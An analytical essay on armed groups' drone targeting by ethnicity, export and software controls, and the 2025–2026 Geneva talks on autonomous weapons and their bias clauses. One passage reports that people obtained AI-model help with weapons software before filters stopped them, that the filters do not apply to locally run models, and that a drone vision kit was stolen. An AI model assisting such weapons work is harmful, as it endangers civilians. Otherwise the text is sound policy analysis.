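An army that follows the law must avoid false positives, and one that ignores the law may still not want to waste weapons. For a group that wants to spread fear, a wrong victim may do almost as well as the right one. A group that wants to drive a minority out of a town also gains if the minority's neighbours flee too. Evidence that software makes ten times as many errors on one population as on another would give such a group no reason to stop.

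Armed groups that target people by identity have rarely needed to recognise faces. When IS took Mosul in 2014, its members marked Christians' houses with a painted Arabic letter. In Rwanda in 1994, militiamen at roadblocks checked identity cards that stated whether the holder was Hutu or Tutsi. In 2023 the Rapid Support Forces and allied militias killed thousands of people from the Masalit ethnic group in and around the Sudanese city of El Geneina, which Human Rights Watch later called ethnic cleansing. The attackers identified people by neighbourhood, language and appearance, and by asking them who they were.

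These proxies are crude, but they are familiar and need no photographs. Software said to recognise ethnicity from the air would probably rely on similar signs, such as headscarves, skin colour or the style of the houses behind people, and would wrongly select anyone else who shared them.

An armed group that controls a town can send men from door to door. Drones are more useful to it when it cannot reach its victims on foot, such as across a front line. Even then, it can attack the place where they live without identifying individuals. *UN calls for drone regulation in conflict zones*, in The Eastleigh Voice, reports that the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, said uncrewed systems were creating "a new circle of hell" for civilians, and that Britain's Africa minister accused both sides in Sudan of using drones against civilians and aid workers. In 2025 a UN commission found that Russian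 drone attacks on civilians in Ukraine's Kherson region amounted to crimes against humanity. The pilots watched live video as they carried out those attacks, so having a human operator does not protect civilians if the operator wants to hit them.

Face recognition would be most useful for killing one well-protected person, such as a politician or a journalist, whose photographs are easy to find. Recognition errors matter to the attacker in such cases, because a failed attempt warns the target. But an attacker often needs only an address or a known appointment to find the target. In November 2021, for example, attackers sent drones with explosives to the home of Iraq's prime minister, Mustafa al-Kadhimi, who survived.

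Many armed groups also have reasons to avoid killing civilians, or at least being seen to do so. The resistance in Myanmar receives money from the diaspora, which might stop giving if the resistance used drones to hunt people by ethnicity. Corey-Boulet and colleagues report that Islamic State's West African branch has used attack drones 15 times since 2024, mostly in clashes with Nigeria's army. So the groups most likely to want identity-based attacks are a minority of those that fly drones, and they are also the least likely to be deterred by poor accuracy. The danger would grow if software became accurate enough to attract groups that now hold back because they care whom they hit.

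### Whether controls and defences work

Governments have had only modest success in keeping the parts away from armed groups. In 2025 the UN's expert panel on Yemen found that sanctions had done relatively little to stop the Houthis buying equipment, according to The Maritime Executive's *UN Report Details Houthis' Attack Capabilities* (2025). Seizures had risen, but the panel attributed most of the increase to attacks on Houthi ports, which had pushed shipments through a port where others could inspect them. According to the UN record of a Security Council meeting that year, France regretted that members had dropped proposals for tighter control of dual-use components, which have both civilian and military uses. Much broader restrictions on Russia have not kept American chips out of its drones either.

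The best evidence that shortages can hurt armed groups comes from Myanmar. Resistance groups there lost much of their advantage when parts became hard to get and the army improved its jamming, although DW does not separate the two effects. This benefited the military government, which was itself using more drones against them. Controls on components weaken whichever side has no state to supply it, which may be the side protecting a threatened community.

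Software is even harder to control. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a forecast written when these drones were still rare, judged that arms control talks were unlikely to stop motivated non-state attackers. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that if states cannot govern piloted drones, which inspectors can at least see, they will find autonomous ones harder still. This seems right, because the same aircraft can carry either kind of software. Software can also be stolen. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that hackers it links to Russian espionage stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system.

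Companies can check their customers and restrict how their products are used. In 2017 the Chinese manufacturer DJI changed its software to stop its drones flying over much of Iraq and Syria, including Mosul. It is unclear how much this hindered IS, which also built its own aircraft and was already losing the city. AI companies can watch for weapons work. Anthropic says it disrupted every case in its report and has added filters to block such requests, but the cell in Yemen had already obtained help with three programmes. These filters don't work on models that people run on their own computers. Anthropic's tests found that such models were behind but already capable enough to cause concern. The company sells models with filters, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but its results for Kimi K3 suggest that the gap was still large for weapons software.

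Controls on explosives would probably work better than controls on cameras or computers, because explosives have fewer innocent buyers and governments already restrict them. These controls help least in countries at war, where unexploded shells and looted ammunition are common.

Defending likely victims does not require knowing which parts or programs an attacker will use. Armies on both sides in Ukraine have put up nets, cut drone cables and fired shotguns at drones, but DW reports that neither has found a reliable way to detect fibre-optic drones. C4ISRNET also lists warning microphones and electromagnetic devices, and notes that the electromagnetic devices can disrupt the defenders' own equipment. Interceptor missiles are too expensive for this purpose, at about $3 million each according to BISI. A village could afford nets over a school or a clinic, but not over its fields and roads.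 Nobody appears to have measured how many civilian lives these defences save.

Another way to protect people is to keep attackers from getting records that identify them. When the Taliban took power in August 2021, they gained control of biometric systems that foreign governments had helped build and that held records of people who had worked for the old government. Aid agencies and armies that collect face images and fingerprints during a war cannot be sure who will control them later. If they keep fewer records, or delete them before they leave, an attacker has less data to search, whether at a roadblock or on a drone.

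## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons and what they say about bias

Export controls and software filters are meant to keep dangerous technology from people who would misuse it, but states have also spent years discussing limits on their own forces. The main talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that 128 states have joined. Its five protocols contain the rules on particular weapons, such as a ban on lasers designed to blind people.

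Members of the convention decide by consensus, so a single state can block a new protocol. They have not restricted the use of any weapon since they tightened the rules on landmines in 1996, though a 2003 protocol covers clearing up unexploded munitions. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's reporting, leaves out the 2003 protocol when it says the convention has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years.

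Experts first discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva in 2014, and governments set up a Group of Governmental Experts in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. From 2023 the group's task was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" without deciding in advance what kind of instrument it would be. This let governments that wanted a treaty and those that opposed one work on the same text.

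### The draft on human control, targets and bias

*Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), the experts' draft as of that December, defines lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) as weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. It would bar states from using one if they could not anticipate and limit its effects as the law of war requires.

The central phrase on human control is "context-appropriate human judgement and control". To ensure this, states should keep the weapons under a responsible chain of command and limit the types of target and the duration, area and number of attacks. The phrase doesn't require a person to approve each strike, so a commander who sent drones to a small area for ten minutes could argue that he had met this standard.

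The draft asked states to restrict the use of autonomous weapons "to military objects". Read literally, this would have ruled out attacks on people, because soldiers are not objects. But the clause was only one of several measures that states "should" take.

The clause on bias is also a recommendation. States should do what they can to "prevent and mitigate" any "unintended bias", including "bias in data sets", throughout a weapon's life. A separate clause covers automation bias. The draft doesn't define bias or mention race, sex, age or disability, and it sets no limit on how far error rates may differ between groups. A state whose detector missed children five times as often as adults could comply by showing that it had tried to do better.

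The word "unintended" also excludes a weapon deliberately set to attack an ethnic group, but the draft forbids that elsewhere by banning attacks directed at civilians.

### How the wording changed

An earlier version of the clause asked states to "detect, correct or mitigate" bias. Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, changed this to "prevent and mitigate" and removed a specific reference to AI models. The chair explained that the clause should cover AI models without being limited to them.

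The new wording is stronger in one way, because replacing "or" with "and" means it calls for both steps instead of allowing a choice. But it no longer mentions detecting bias, and an army has to measure a difference between groups before it can correct it. The draft's clause on testing calls for realistic simulations but not for separate results by group.

Some observers the chair consulted in January 2026 wanted a stronger link between bias and the law of war, especially distinction. That March the campaign group Stop Killer Robots objected in *Box IV* (2026) that the part of the text containing the bias clause described its contents as additional to states' legal obligations. If avoiding bias is part of distinction and precautions, as Bruun and Bo's argument suggests, an army that ignores a known bias may be breaking the law, but if it is an additional measure, the army has only disregarded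 advice.

By July 2026 the draft no longer included the limit on targets, but it still had the bias clause in early September, when the experts held their last session. Human Rights Watch (2026) asked states to keep the clause. On the day before the session ended, Armenia welcomed the draft's "safeguards concerning reliability and bias", according to the automatic transcript in United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

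Most of the changes to other safeguards came on the final day. Prokerala's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) summarises a Washington Post report based on documents and interviews with three people familiar with the closed meeting. American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text. They removed the requirements that autonomous weapons be "predictable" and "reliable", that their users consider ethics, and that humans review AI-identified military targets before an attack. Each of the two delegations had about ten legal experts, nearly double the number in many other delegations.

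Removing "reliable" from the draft took away a strong reason to test how often a weapon is wrong and about whom. Some of these deletions had a reasonable justification. The chair had acknowledged that some delegations did not regard certain terms as agreed legal language with a shared meaning, and lawyers are right to be wary of undefined words that could later become obligations. But states could have defined "reliable" instead of removing it.

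The phrase on human control also changed, to "control and human judgment". Human Rights Watch had wanted the word "human" attached to both nouns. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the old wording but accepted the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. Turkey stated for the record that the references to control and judgment create no new legal standards and do not require constant direct human control.

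The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September. Press accounts of the deletions do not mention the bias clause, so it probably stayed in the report.

### November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference, which began in Geneva on 16 November, had to decide what to do with the experts' work. It was due to end on the 20th but ran until just before 5 a.m. on the 21st. The fullest account of how the text changed is Løvold (2026), *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that campaigns on international law, and is openly disappointed with the result.

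Russia blocked the agenda on the Monday. During the week a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states supported a one-year deadline. By Thursday evening the main parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. Supporters then gave way, first accepting an instrument with binding and non-binding elements in place of the "protocol". By two on Saturday morning it was simply an instrument that states would "negotiate, by consensus", including prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

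The conference therefore gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". According to Jurist, the states put off deciding whether the instrument will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

News reports described the decision very differently. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story, says the effort "ran aground", while The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), from Agence France-Presse, says countries opened a path towards an agreement. Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni chaired the conference, called the decision a significant step forward. It improved on the old mandate, because the experts may now draft an instrument instead of a list of elements for one. But it fell far short of what most members wanted, and Russia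 or the United States can still veto the result.

Russia and the United States were the main opponents of a treaty mandate. Israel also opposed a timetable for a binding instrument, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), and Turkey had said in September that the experts' work should not become the basis for one. The director of Stop Killer Robots told Newsweek that only about a dozen states were opposed (Edwards, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, 2026). The campaign counted 98 states at the conference that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Its worldwide count of 130 supporters exceeds the convention's membership, so it must include states outside the convention.

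### The reasons each side gives

Supporters of a treaty argue that the existing laws of war were written without automated targeting decisions in mind. Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) led the push for quick negotiations. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, complained that technology was moving faster than diplomacy. The stronger argument is that general rules leave too much open. Norway, France and the United States differ on how sure an attacker must be of a target, and no existing treaty specifies how to turn any of their standards into a threshold.

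The United States prefers voluntary norms to a treaty and would largely leave controls to individual states, in line with the law of war. Russia argues that the law of war already governs these weapons and that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against defence interests. Existing law does cover a good deal. It already protected the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia as a civilian object, and the attack there appears to have broken rules in Additional Protocol I of 1977. But Russia is party to that protocol, and its apparent failure to follow it weakens its argument that existing law is sufficient.

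The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban that the experts' text did not contain. It would prohibit developing or using autonomous weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The quoted wording closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty that banned such mines. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, has called for a similar ban.

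The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic combat situation in which using autonomous weapons against people would not carry a significant risk of unlawful harm to civilians or to wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also warns that armed groups could acquire or modify these weapons, and that police might use them even though human rights law allows force only as a last resort.

The ICRC's other proposal would limit autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles, military radars and warships. Other objects become military targets only because of how someone uses them, and that can change. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that an army borrows to carry soldiers and then returns. A weapon trained to attack the bus could still attack it after it was back on its ordinary route.

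The ban on targeting people would solve most of the demographic problem in autonomous weapons, because a weapon that is not allowed to select people cannot select one group more often than another. States that reject the ban therefore need the bias clause much more than states that accept it. Limiting targets to objects that are military by nature would also protect groups whose ordinary vehicles resemble military ones, like the farmers with canvas-covered lorries on the invented road. But a detector could mistake a lorry for a tank, so it would still need testing.

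Ukraine has reasons both to support and to oppose a treaty on autonomous weapons. Bot Mutiny lists it alongside European and NATO states, separately from the seven that wanted a treaty within a year. A ban on autonomous attacks on people would resemble the reported rule of Ukraine's own ministry, and would still allow the weapons Ukraine tested in Crimea if those look only for equipment. But Fedorov wanted drones that search for and destroy targets once jamming has cut every link. Ukraine also has reason to fear a treaty that binds it and not Russia. In 2025 it moved to leave the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which Russia never joined. Any treaty on autonomous weapons could lose members in the same way if it did not include their likely enemies.

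Some campaigners now want to move negotiations out of the CCW, as states did for the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. The UN General Assembly is one alternative because it decides by vote. In November 2025 its disarmament committee voted 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, for a resolution aimed at negotiations. The United States and Russia voted against it. A year earlier only Russia, Belarus and North Korea had opposed a similar resolution in the Assembly. These resolutions are not binding, and a treaty negotiated there might not include the countries that make most of the weapons. The best argument for going ahead without those countries is that the mine ban reduced the use of mines even by some states that never joined.

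### The American directive

The best-known national rule is the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons, which the Biden administration issued in its current form in 2023. It requires the AI in such weapons to follow the department's ethical principles, one of which is to take "deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias". NATO's 2021 principles for military AI are similar, and Britain's 2022 defence AI policy lists "bias and harm mitigation" among its principles. Like the Geneva draft, these texts call for efforts to reduce bias but set no maximum difference in error rates.

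In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum ordering the department to update the directive within 90 days, according to a report from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* ("US and Russia reported to have weakened safety clauses in UN talks on AI weapons") (谭, 2026). The department had published no new version by late September, so the 2023 text was still the public rule. 谭, who also draws on the Washington Post, reports that several of the directive's provisions resemble those that American diplomats helped delete in Geneva.

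One explanation is that the administration also intends to drop these provisions at home. Another is that it may be willing to keep some of them as its own policy, which it can change at any time, but not as an international commitment. The new text, and in particular whether it keeps the sentence on bias, will show which explanation is closer to the truth.

### Testing the rules on the cases

The table applies the main proposals to cases from Ukraine and Gaza. For Bakhmut it assumes that Kokhanovskyy's account is accurate.

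| Case | Experts' definition | Human review of targets found by AI (deleted) | ICRC ban on targeting people | ICRC limit to objects military by nature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone holding a lock after jamming | Probably outside | Pilot chose the target | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Molniya sent to a petrol station | Probably inside | Not met | Not broken | Broken |
| Quadcopters near Bakhmut | Inside | Not met | Broken | Broken |
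| Lavender's list | Outside | Officers might have passed | Does not apply | Does not apply |

Whether the jammed drone counts as autonomous depends on how people chose its target. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained on the last day of the September session that a "specific group of targets" means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. If they choose only a class of targets and the weapon finds its members, the weapon counts as autonomous. A pilot who marks one truck has chosen a specific target, so ordinary terminal guidance appears to fall outside the definition.

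However, the chair also said that "what matters is what a system is capable of doing". A drone that could pick its own targets might therefore count as autonomous even on a flight where the pilot marked the target. As more capable software spreads, the definition could cover many drones that still fly under a pilot's direction.

None of the main proposals addresses the most distinctive error of terminal guidance, in which the tracker can jump to something the pilot never marked. A reliability requirement would have come closest, but it would have applied only to weapons that met the definition. Directive 3000.09 also covers semi-autonomous weapons, but it binds only American forces.

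The Molniya in Zaporizhzhia probably falls inside the definition, since its code reportedly listed kinds of object and the drone found one on its own. Russia could argue that the propane tanks at the chosen station were a group its planners had selected. That would depend on whether the planners had picked out those particular tanks, for example on a satellite image, or had only programmed the drone to look for tanks. Investigators would need the mission data to find out.

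The ban on targeting people would not have covered this strike, although it killed three, because the drone's target was apparently an object. The limit to objects that are military by nature would have ruled the strike out, because a petrol station is never military by nature. Investigators would not have had to determine whether the station was supplying the army, as they must under existing law. The deleted review clause would have required a person to check the tank before the attack, which is impossible with a drone that has no radio link. The clause would in effect have banned this kind of weapon, which helps to explain why states developing such weapons wanted it removed.

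The strongest rules do little about Gaza, because Lavender was a decision-support system and the clauses on "bias in data sets" and automation bias don't cover software of this kind. Otherwise, the first clause fits the reported fault in Lavender's training quite well, since the examples of militants included civil defence workers, and the second fits the 20-second checks.

Even the deleted clause would have been a weak safeguard there. It would have required humans to review targets, and the officers did review them, but only long enough to hear whether the voice was male. A useful rule would have to specify what the reviewer must check, what evidence the reviewer must see, and how many cases one person may decide in a day.

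A ban on autonomous weapons that target people could even make such lists more attractive. An army forbidden to let a drone choose its victims could still comply by having software choose them and an officer approve each one in seconds.
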